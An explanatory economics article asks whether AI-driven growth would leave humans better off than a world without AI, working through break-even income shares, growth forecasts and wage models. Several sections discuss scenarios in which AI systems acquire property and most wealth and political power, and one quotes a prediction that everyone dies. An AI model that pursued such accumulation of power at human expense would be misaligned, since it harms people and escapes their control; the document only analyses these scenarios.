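# Would AI-driven growth leave humans better off than if AI had never existed?

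## What does it mean to be better off than if AI had never existed?

Some economists and technologists argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would enlarge the economy so much that people could live comfortably on a small share of its income, even if AI systems or their owners held most of the wealth and power. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do all the economically valuable work humans do. Proponents of the argument accept that people may lose their jobs, their economic importance and much of their say in public affairs, but hold that people would still end up richer than if AI had never existed. Whether they are right depends on how fast the economy grows, how much of its income goes to humans, and which humans receive it.

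### The retirement argument

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to fully automate work, expects humans to become economically obsolete after AGI, and expects this to happen peacefully. Artificial minds, along with humans who upgrade their own cognition, would capture most of the wealth, political influence and social power, and everyone else would matter less and less. He does not think that humans will stay in charge or that the legal system will keep its present form, but he predicts that humans will have "a comfortable retirement". He means "retirement" fairly literally. Retired people already trade property and government benefits, rather than labor, for goods and services, and Barnett expects humanity as a whole to do the same.

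Trade carries much of the weight here. In an entry of April 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), a running thread of short notes, he argued that AIs whose aims differ from ours would probably seek legal personhood, take jobs and acquire property rather than overthrow anybody. Because "the world is not zero sum", such AIs could leave humans better off on balance. (Why they would go on respecting human property once they no longer had to is a separate question, and Barnett has separate reasons for it.)

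In a second version, humans still own the machines. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, predict that full automation, in which machines can replace human labor in every task needed for production, will make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, while living standards rise sharply. They argue that both can happen because people also live on investments, rents and government transfers. They point to Qatar, where migrants make up roughly 94 percent of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous pensions and early retirement. Because an AI workforce could grow to trillions of digital workers and robots, they call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. They conclude that even small holdings of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement.

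### Who owns the AI

Qatar's migrants don't own the gas fields or set the pensions, so the comparison with Qatar fits *Life after work*, where humans own the machines. It fits Barnett's other forecast poorly, because there the workforce holds most of the property and political influence. The two settings therefore need separate answers throughout.

Suppose first that some humans own the AI. It is then a tool, like a tractor, and its earnings go to its owner. All income is human income, so if the economy is larger than it would have been without AI, the average human has more money by definition. Only the division of that money among people is uncertain. According to the economist David Friedman, people who have wealth or are willing to save will likely gain from the shift toward capital, while people who have only labor to sell will lose.

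If AI systems own property and bargain for themselves, part of total income goes to them instead of humans, so even the average human can lose while the economy grows rapidly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes a scenario of this kind, in which growth accelerates but AI captures a rising share of the economy and people do not benefit. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Assadi argues for granting AIs property rights as a way to protect humans. *Dos Capital*, a commentary on models of wealth after full automation, criticizes these models for assuming that AIs never acquire substantial private property, and questions the expectation that humans will keep most of the capital over time.

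Economists usually divide total income into a labor share, which workers receive as wages, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and firms. In the United States the split is roughly 60 to 40. Full automation would push the labor share down, possibly close to nothing. If humans own everything, this moves income from some humans to others. If AIs own things too, the share of income that reaches humans has the following parts:

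human share = wages + the part of capital income that humans own + transfers from AIs to humans

A transfer is income received without work or ownership, such as a pension, a welfare payment or a gift. Transfers from one human to another matter a great deal to the person who gets them, but they cancel out when all human income is added up, so they cannot raise the total. Once wages are negligible, that total depends on what humans own and on what AIs pay in taxes or give away.

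### Compared with what?

The no-AI baseline is the path human living standards would have taken if nobody had ever built AI, and that path rises over time. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical forecasts of US agencies and private forecasters at 2.0 percent growth a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. At 2 percent, an economy with an income of 100 today reaches 181 in thirty years. A population that ends up with 140 in an AI economy is therefore worse off than if AI had never existed, even though it is richer than today.

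The difference is easy to miss because writers on AI often measure progress from the present. *Life after work*, for example, promises most people living standards far above what counts as prosperous today, but many futures without AI would also meet that standard, given enough time.

One can also compare an AI economy with the same economy on better terms, such as different ownership or taxes. Suppose that people get 200 out of an AI economy with a total income of 1,745, which is more than the no-AI baseline of 181. If another workable arrangement of the same technology would have given them 500, telling them that they are better off than without AI is a poor answer to their complaint. The terms also involve more than money. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* accepts that sufficiently strong AI could end material want, through a universal basic income or even the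 charity of a rich minority. Its concern is that present imbalances of power would grow and then become permanent, which someone could believe while fully accepting the retirement argument.

The word "positive-sum" is ambiguous in a similar way. An arrangement is positive-sum if its total gains, measured against a stated alternative, are large enough for every party to gain. When Barnett speaks of gains from trade with AIs, the alternative is that the AIs exist but people do not trade with them. The right to refuse a trade gives both sides some assurance of gaining relative to that alternative, but not relative to a world in which the AIs never appeared, because their appearance changes what a person gets by refusing. For example, a translator who accepts a low fee in 2040 gains by accepting, or she would have turned the work down. She may still earn less than if machine translation had never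 existed, and free trade from then on need not make up the difference. She also cannot simply return to the old economy if, as Friedman notes, she would first have to bid land and capital away from their new uses.

Economists have a stricter standard, the Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Growth alone delivers only a potential Pareto improvement, in which the winners gain enough to compensate the losers but don't have to do so.

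In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) show how AI could raise total output while leaving some workers worse off than they would have been without it. They model the US economy as a collection of tasks, let AI take over some of the cognitive ones, and compare each result with the same economy without AI. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios. In the most extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32 percent above the no-AI path, while the wages and employment of cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) fall well below it. The economy gains almost three times what those workers lose. Restoring their income would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, and everyone else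 would still be more than 20 percent ahead. Korinek and colleagues add that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent, and that compensation after past displacements has mostly not happened on its own.

Even the potential improvement can be small. In one case of the same model, AI displaces many workers but makes the work it affects only moderately more productive, and the supply of capital responds slowly. Output is then 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, and fully compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84 percent of the gain.

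### The break-even share

How small a share of an AI economy could humans live on without losing anything? Let *N* be total income on the no-AI baseline at some future date, *A* the total income of the AI economy at the same date, and *s* the fraction of *A* that reaches humans. Without AI, humans receive all of *N*. If the number of people is the same in both worlds, the average human gains when

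*s* × *A* > *N*, which is to say when *s* > *N* / *A*.

The break-even share, *N* / *A*, is the fraction of total income that would leave humans in an AI economy as well off as on the no-AI baseline. If both economies start at the same size and grow at steady yearly rates, *g* without AI and *a* with it, the break-even share after *t* years is ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *a*))^*t*.

If an economy without AI starts with an income of 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, it reaches 181 after thirty years. With AI and 3 percent growth, it reaches 243, and humans need about 75 percent of that to have as much income as they would have had without AI. At 10 percent growth, income reaches 1,745 and the share they need falls to about 10 percent. At 20 percent, income reaches 23,738 and they need less than 1 percent.

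| Yearly growth with AI | Income after 30 years | Break-even share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 243 | 91% | 82% | 75% |
| 10% | 1,745 | 47% | 22% | 10% |
| 20% | 23,738 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |

The retirement argument is most attractive in the bottom right corner of this table, where people could lose 99 percent of the economy and still be better off than if AI had never existed.

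The shorter horizons, in the columns to the left, are less favorable. After ten years of 10 percent growth, which would be extraordinary by historical standards, humans still need 47 percent of all income to break even, and they have to live through those years before reaching the thirtieth. Whether humans gain on the baseline depends on how fast their share of income falls compared with the break-even share, which shrinks by about 7 percent a year at 10 percent growth and 15 percent a year at 20 percent growth. If their actual share shrinks more slowly than that, they pull ahead of the baseline; if it shrinks faster, any lead they had shrinks too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a scenario in which AI captures all the effects of the acceleration, so humans get exactly what they would have got without it.

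By the same reasoning, any group that would receive a fraction *b* of income without AI needs a fraction *b* × *N* / *A* of income in the AI economy to break even. US workers as a class receive about 60 percent of income today. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output is 1.32 times its no-AI level, so workers break even with a labor share of 60 / 1.32, or about 45 percent. The labor share falls to 45 percent in that scenario, so workers as a class earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher than it would have been.

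### The average, the median and the person who owns nothing

Everything so far concerns averages. The median person, who has as many people with higher incomes as with lower ones, can become worse off even while average income rises sharply.

Suppose an economy has ten people, and humans own all the AI. After thirty years without AI, one owner of capital has an income of 55, eight workers with small savings have 15 each, and one person who owns nothing earns 6 from casual work, for a total of 181. With AI and 10 percent growth, the total is 1,745. Suppose the owner then gets 1,647, the eight workers get 12 each because their wages shrank faster than their savings grew, and the tenth person gets 2. Average income is about 175 instead of 18, but the median is 12 instead of 15, and nine of the ten people are worse off than if AI had never existed. A transfer of 28, or 1.6 percent of total income,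 would bring all nine back to where they would have been. The growth could therefore leave no one worse off at very little cost, but the nine don't benefit from it unless someone makes the transfer.

The figures in the Korinek model are milder but show the same pattern. In the extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7 percent above the no-AI path, with wages 11.5 percent below that path in cognitive occupations and 33.6 percent above it in all others. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, cognitive workers make up 62.2 percent of US workers, so the average wage is higher than it would be without AI even though most workers are in the group whose wages are lower. These figures cover wages, not household incomes. The model does not follow individuals, and some cognitive workers own shares that would do very well,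 so the results can't show what happens to the median household.

A comparison of medians can also miss losses that a Pareto test would catch. If electricians' incomes rise and software engineers' incomes fall, the median may hardly change even though the engineers are worse off.

A person with no assets whose labor earns nothing will have no income unless someone makes her a transfer, even if the economy grows 23,738-fold. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people who own negligible capital before full automation and have only their wages may lead dreary lives and "perhaps even starve". They judge this risk to be quite small for citizens of high-income democracies, because they expect welfare states to keep growing, but most of the world's people are not citizens of such countries.

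### How fast would the economy grow?

The retirement argument assumes that people can live well on a very small share of the economy, which won't be true if growth with AI is 3 percent a year. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) finds that published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent. By 2035, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates approaches a quadrillion dollars, more than ten years of current world output.

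The economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast is at the low end. He estimates that AI will raise US output by a total of 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years, or by up to 1.56 percent if there is a large investment boom, as quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). On those figures, the break-even share after a decade is still about 99 percent. Cunningham's table in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) includes many forecasts in the middle, such as the 1.5 points of extra growth a year that Goldman Sachs economists projected in 2023. Most of the high forecasts come from people close to the industry. Moll and Imas collect several in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent growth a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher,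 advises people to expect doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

The economists Moll and Imas are enthusiastic about what AI systems will be able to do, but they think double-digit growth within ten to fifteen years is extremely unlikely. They concede that growth can explode in a textbook model if machines replace labor everywhere, because labor is then no longer a bottleneck. But for that to happen, several conditions must hold at once. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on the goods that machines make instead of shifting their money to things that stay scarce. Firms need customers and a reason to invest, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value, and automated research has to speed up technology itself. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. That would already be massive, since an economy growing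 4.7 percent a year doubles in fifteen years. They have bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

The best evidence on what a wider set of experts believes comes from a survey by Karger and colleagues of economists, AI industry and policy experts, forecasters with a proven record and members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent growth a year. The answers most relevant to the retirement argument concern a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance and expected it to bring growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050. The AI experts expected 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

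The table below converts the forecasts into break-even shares. The last column is calculated by holding each growth rate for thirty years and comparing the result with 2 percent growth without AI, though most of these forecasts were meant for much shorter periods.

| Forecast | Yearly growth | Share humans need after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Survey median (Karger and colleagues) | 2.5% | 86% |
| Economists, rapid AI progress (Karger and colleagues) | 3.5% | 65% |
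| Baseline of Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 42–56% |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress (Morningstar) | 5.3% | 38% |
| Amodei, as quoted by Moll and Imas | 10–15% | 3–10% |
| Aschenbrenner, as quoted by Moll and Imas | 30% | 0.07% |

So humans could thrive on a small share of income only if growth were faster than most surveyed economists expect, even if AI becomes as capable as its builders hope. But the economists are very uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, gives an 80 percent interval of 1.0 to 7.0 percent for growth in 2050 under rapid progress. The bottom of that range is below the no-AI baseline. If growth stayed there, the break-even share would exceed 100 percent, so the average person would be worse off than without AI even if humans received all the income.

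Cunningham attributes the wide disagreement among informed people mainly to different expectations about the pace of AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance in their long-run forecasts, and found that most of the disagreement is about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it will arrive. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that different assumptions can produce very different forecasts from the same formula. Using that formula, Acemoglu gets about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get 0.5 to 1.3. Better data on the formula's inputs would narrow part of the gap.

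The economists' median forecast is not settled. Double-digit growth has little precedent in rich countries, but a machine that can do every job has little precedent either, so forecasts based on past technologies may be unreliable. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that builds its own growth models, reports a shift toward thinking that explosive growth could occur in a wider range of scenarios than the institute had anticipated. Current data cannot settle the question. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effects on aggregate productivity and the labor market appear small so far. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* reports forecasts of 1.9 to 2.5 percent growth for 2027. These figures are consistent both with AI's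 effects staying modest and with their soon becoming large, because the scenarios in the model of Korinek and colleagues hardly diverge before 2028.

### What the growth rate does not settle

The automation that speeds up growth also reduces labor's share of income. Across the three scenarios in the Korinek model, output in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent above the no-AI path, and the labor share is 59.4, 56.1 and 45.2 percent, respectively. An estimate of how people would fare therefore cannot combine the growth rate from an optimistic forecast with today's division of income. When people's work is worth little, their income depends on how much capital they own, what governments and donors pay them, and how well they can bargain with the owners of the remaining capital.

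The arithmetic also assumes that humans survive to receive their share, which a growth forecast cannot guarantee. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead".

The value of an income depends on what it can buy. Total output can multiply because AI systems build data centers, power plants and more AI systems, largely for one another. If humans' share of that output comes to ten times their present income, and films, medicines and legal advice cost almost nothing, people can have plenty of all three, but whether they can also afford a house depends on who else wants the land.

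## What would happen to wages and prices?

Most people live mainly on wages, so wages will largely determine how the typical person fares. Average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, despite repeated fears that machines would lower them, and most economists expect new technology to create at least as many opportunities as it destroys. AGI could break this pattern because it could take the new jobs as well as the old ones. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below what it takes to stay alive within the next 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100 years.

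### A hundredfold increase in workers

Barnett starts from a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

*Y* is output, *L* is labor, *K* is physical capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* are positive numbers that add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market, firms pay a worker what one more worker adds to output, which economists call the marginal product of labor. Differentiating the formula gives

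wage = *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*

Because *a* is below 1, the exponent on *L* is negative, so the wage falls as labor becomes more plentiful. Each additional worker has fewer machines to work with and so adds less to output. An AI that can replace any worker has the same effect in this formula as a huge increase in *L*.

Let *a* be 0.6, which is roughly labor's share of US income, and suppose that AI multiplies effective labor 100-fold while capital and technology stay as they were. The wage then falls to 100^−0.4, or about 16%, of its earlier level, so someone who used to earn $50,000 earns about $8,000. Technology would have to improve about 6.3-fold to restore her wage.

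Output rises about 16-fold. If the economy's income was originally 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital, it is now 1,585. Human workers earn about 10 of that, AI workers earn 941, and physical capital earns 634. If humans own the AIs, the average person is 16 times richer. If the AIs keep their own earnings but humans still own all the physical capital, the average person is more than six times richer. In both cases, a person who owns nothing loses 84 percent of her income.

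Barnett himself calls this version of the argument potentially misleading, because AI workers would also build factories and do research. If *b* is 0.4, so that the exponents add up to 1, the result depends on how much the capital stock grows:

| Growth in effective labor | Growth in capital | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | none | 16% |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 40% |
| 100-fold | 100-fold | 100% |
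| 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 251% |

Wages therefore fall only if capital lags behind. Barnett thinks it might lag for a while. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railroad network would take enormous effort and many permits.

Scarce inputs, such as land, are a more lasting problem because nobody can quickly make more of them. Suppose land has an exponent of 0.1 in the formula and capital has an exponent of 0.3. If labor and capital both grow 100-fold while land stays fixed, the wage falls to 63 percent of its old level. If they grow a million-fold, it falls to 25 percent. Better technology can make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett finds it plausible that wages would keep rising for many years after AGI arrives. He doesn't think they can rise forever. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply output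 per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

When technology stops improving, more AI workers would push wages down, much as population growth did in farming societies. Wages in those societies could not stay below what workers needed to eat, because workers would starve and labor would become scarcer. AI workers need only energy and hardware, so wages could settle at a level that pays for those but is too low for a human to survive on.

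The two parts of Barnett's forecast rest on different grounds. We can infer little about the next 20 years from physical limits. Wages would collapse that soon only if capital, land or energy fell far behind the number of AI workers and technology improved too slowly to compensate. Nobody has measured how likely that is.

### Is AI more like a worker or a machine?

In a reply to Barnett, the writer Jason Crawford questions why AI should count as labor. The power loom replaced weavers and the railroad replaced wagon drivers, yet economists count looms and trains as capital, and wages rose as they spread. Trains made freight so cheap that people shipped far more of it, and industries such as car making and big-box retail grew up later. Crawford expects AI, like those machines, to take over work unevenly. He thinks it will replace call centers soon, while human doctors will last a long time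 because of licensing, the consequences of mistakes and patients' wish to deal with a person. He expects workers whose tasks disappear to move up to supervising AIs, and many to start businesses that would have been too expensive to staff before.

This is a good account of partial automation, where every cheap machine makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It is less persuasive once AI can do the supervising too, and Crawford largely accepts this. He expects that humans would then live as owners, like a board of directors for the whole economy, and doubts that the word "wages" would mean much. His optimism about full automation therefore depends on humans owning property. He also sets aside the possibility that AIs become legal persons who negotiate their own pay, so his reply does not cover a world where AIs own property too.

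Another reason Crawford finds mass poverty amid abundance hard to believe is that if nobody earned anything, nobody could buy the products. But an economy can do without mass customers if the owners of capital have other uses for its output. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that once machines can build machines, two people competing to own the most capital could in principle be enough for nearly all income to go to capital.

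### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some people answer Barnett with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. She should therefore cook and trade her meals for the AI's reports, because she can get up to ten reports for a meal instead of the one she would have written in the same time.

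She gains from the trade, but the principle doesn't set a minimum for her wage. Her customers could get 100 meals from an hour of AI work, so she cannot earn more per hour than a hundredth of what an hour of AI work costs. If the AI costs $2 an hour, she earns at most two cents an hour. Crawford concedes this point to Barnett.

The cook's two cents may go further than expected, because the AIs' work is cheap for her too. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, gives the example of a shoemaker who gets much less for each pair of shoes but may live better because everything else costs much less. Whether this happens depends on the price of scarce inputs. The cook's two cents will pay someone to cook her a meal but may not buy the ingredients, because growing food takes land and energy that the AI economy also uses.

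### When better machines raise the average wage

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) proves that better technology raises the average real wage if four conditions hold. Doubling all inputs must double output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Firms must compete fully. The interest rate must stay constant. The price of investment goods, such as machines and buildings, must not rise relative to the price of consumer goods. Most data suggest that investment goods have been getting relatively cheaper.

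In *Robot arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning reason that better technology produces extra output, which has to go to somebody. If machines get cheaper and the interest rate stays the same, the owner of a given machine earns no more than before, so the gain goes to workers. Labor's share of income can still fall, because there may be many more machines. Most workers could also lose while the average wage rises, although Caselli and Manning prove that, under their assumptions, at least one type of worker must gain. In the abstract of the 2019 version, they say more cautiously that new technology is unlikely to lower wages for all workers.

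This seems to contradict Barnett, but his pessimistic cases don't meet Caselli and Manning's conditions. When labor grows 100-fold and capital stays fixed, the return on capital rises 16-fold, so the interest rate is not constant. When land is scarce, doubling labor and capital no longer doubles output. Caselli and Manning discuss a similar case, in which robots need a rare mineral and the benefits go to the mineral's owners.

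A rise in the interest rate can leave workers worse off even when technology raises output. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year using capital worth 300. If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, owners of capital receive an extra 3 a year, so workers as a group lose unless the technology adds more than 3 to output. An economy growing at 20 percent a year would probably have much higher interest rates than ours, since investors would compete for funds and people who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save. The condition is therefore least likely to hold in the fast-growth case, which the retirement argument depends on. Caselli and Manning compare settled economies and leave out the transition between them, so their result could be right in the long run and still fail for decades.

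Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, shows another way for wages to fall, even with constant returns to scale. Some capital, such as offices and hand tools, helps people work, and some produces without people. If the second kind becomes far more productive, investors move their money into it, and people are left with only the most necessary tools. In his example, wages then sink toward zero unless the technology that helps people also improves quickly enough.

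Trammell thinks that economic theory alone cannot tell us whether full automation would raise or lower wages. He also argues that, contrary to a common intuition, people could still earn a decent wage even if a robot could do their day's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour could do a day's skilled work, it would be very valuable, and power companies would charge accordingly. Its price would stay low only if electricity were so plentiful, and other inputs so scarce, that one more day's work added little. He thinks land and raw materials do little to limit the economy for now, because only a small share of total income pays for them. That is reassuring for an economy a few times larger than today's, but much less so for one 237 times larger, the size it would reach after thirty years of 20 percent annual growth.

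### Wages that rise while labor's share disappears

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, is more hopeful about wages but expects labor's share of income to vanish. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI can do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which growth does not depend on. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, growing food and advancing science. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics.

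In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. If humans kept a bottleneck task to themselves, the whole economy would soon be waiting for them, and it would pay to direct some of the growing supply of compute at that task. People may keep some of the supplementary work. Leaving that work aside, output becomes a simple sum:

*Y* = *A* × (compute + human work measured in compute)

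One unit of compute now adds *A* to output, so a person earns *A* times the compute it would take to replace her. If the compute needed to do an hour of a plumber's work rents for $30, the plumber earns $30 an hour. People whose supplementary work AI has not taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate their work too.

Wages don't fall to zero in this model, because the compute that would replace the plumber has other valuable uses. Rental prices for AI chips offer some support for this. In a 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that Nvidia's H100 AI chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips were better and the world had much more compute.

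Labor's share of income does fall toward zero, because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. At those rates, eight billion brains would still outperform all the computers by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain performs, and compute grew a thousandfold every 27 years, as it did from 1980 to 2007, human work would still earn half of all income 44 to 62 years from now. Compute has grown faster since 2007, and AI may need much less of it than a brain does, so the fall could come much sooner. These figures show only that the decline could take anywhere from a few years to a lifetime.

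Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. In the proof, he imagines workers setting up an economy without AI, and he concedes that the argument fails if they would have to compete with the AI economy for other scarce inputs. Because the result is about total wages, some workers can still lose. It also compares wages with those before AGI, not with the no-AI baseline. If wages held steady for thirty years, they would end up 45 percent below a baseline that grew 2 percent a year.

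Wages do better in the second half of Restrepo's paper, where AI also does scientific research. New technology then makes a unit of compute and an hour of human work more productive in the same proportion, so wages grow as fast as technology does. That rate equals the growth rate of compute divided by *β*, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grew by 20 percent a year and *β* were 2, wages would grow by 10 percent a year and output by 30 percent. After thirty years labor would receive less than 1 percent of all income, but under his assumptions a worker with no property would earn about 17 times her present wage, compared with 1.8 times without AI. Barnett and Restrepo disagree mainly about whether land, energy and other scarce inputs would limit wage growth.

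### A slow transition or a jagged one

Restrepo describes two routes to this future. In the first, researchers work out how to automate jobs before there is enough compute to do it everywhere. Firms automate the tasks that need the least compute first, and workers gradually move to those that need more. A bookkeeper might give up data entry, then tax forms, and end up mostly advising clients. Total wages rise throughout, but her own wage dips while AI is taking over one of her tasks and recovers once she has moved to others.

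In the second case, compute is plentiful and automation is limited by knowing how to do it. Each time researchers work out how to automate a task, firms adopt the method at once and employment in that task collapses. People whose work AI cannot yet do may earn very high wages for a time, because their work is the bottleneck for everything else. When AI learns the last task that a group of workers can do, their wage drops suddenly to the cost of the compute that replaces them. Total wages can also fall at times along the way. The long-run wage is the same in both cases, but the path wages take to reach it may matter more to a fifty-year-old with a mortgage.

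### What cheaper goods do for a given wage

What people can buy depends on prices as well as wages, so automation can help them as consumers while hurting them as workers. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 40 on things that AI can produce and 60 on everything else. If AI makes the first group 90 percent cheaper, the same purchases cost 64 instead of 100. The household could then take a 30 percent pay cut and still buy about 9 percent more than before. If AI lowers those prices by only 5 percent, the same pay cut means the household can buy about 29 percent less.

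The AI Frontiers essay concludes from this reasoning that workers should hope for AI that far outperforms them, because AI that is only slightly cheaper than a person takes the job without benefiting consumers much. The model by Korinek and colleagues includes such a case, in which compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain. Trammell told Patel that he thinks this would happen only in a fairly narrow range of cases, since AI able to replace whole professions would probably also make the economy grow quickly.

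The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that US innovators had kept about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. Competitors copied the innovations and drove prices down. The same may happen with AI if many firms offer similar systems, but a few firms that controlled the best models and the chips could keep more of the value.

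Cheap goods can raise labor's share of income, as long as people remain necessary for something. The AI Frontiers essay uses the example of corn, which costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while corn chips cost about $4 a pound. Farm machines are so productive that hardly any of that $4 goes to farming. Most of it pays for transport, processing and shop work, which still take many people. Computers have spread into almost every job, yet US firms' spending on computer equipment and software has peaked at about 4 percent of GDP. Spending drifts toward whatever is hardest to automate, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Under full automation, no task would still need people, and the essay accepts that workers would then get a vanishingly small share of income.

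Even before that, price cuts can offset only a limited loss of pay. In the example above, free goods would save the household 40, which cannot make up for a pay cut of more than 40 percent. If half of its other spending is rent, and rents double because AI companies and their owners want the land, a 30 percent pay cut leaves the household 26 percent worse off despite the 90 percent price cut. Someone with no income gains nothing from lower prices unless they fall to zero.

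### Work that people want a human to do

Some work may stay human because customers insist on a person doing it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts. He expects it to grow because people change what they buy as they get richer, and rich households already spend disproportionately on restaurants, entertainment and education. About 40 percent of US workers worked on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than to changes in relative prices.

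In an experiment, Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints that they described as made with or without AI. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print, but only 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. This suggests that buyers care who made a thing, though bids on art prints are weak evidence about employment across a whole country. Imas claims only that labor would keep a substantial share of the economy, and he accepts that this share may shrink. He is more worried about developing countries, which depend on selling commodities to rich ones.

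In the Forethought essay, Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human performers could, in theory, push labor's share of income toward 100 percent. If machine-made goods became so abundant that nobody wanted more of them, people would spend the rest of their money on human performances, the only thing still scarce.

He doubts that this will happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers, but people came to want cars and smartphones too. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of US soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other companies kept bringing out new drinks, even though its fans still like it. Time is also limited, so people may turn down even a free human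 concert to spend the evening on entertainment devised by AI. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1 percent of US GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

Wages also depend on who owns the AI. If humans own it, rich owners can hire other people as teachers, cooks and musicians, and a person with no property can earn a living that way. If AIs own most of the economy, they have no obvious reason to hire humans for these jobs. Patel says in the interview that people would spend part of their income on machine-made goods, while the machine economy would buy little from them. Humans can redistribute purchasing power by working for one another, but this doesn't increase the amount of food, housing and medicine that they can buy from AIs as a group.

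### What the labor market shows so far

The most detailed US evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records of millions of workers from the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026, to compare jobs with high and low exposure to AI. The paper finds no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. This gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. According to SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy research, other studies have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

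Other economists doubt that AI is responsible. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young workers with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. A generally weak job market for young people would explain this pattern better than AI would. That explanation does not refute the ADP result, which compares young people in different occupations.

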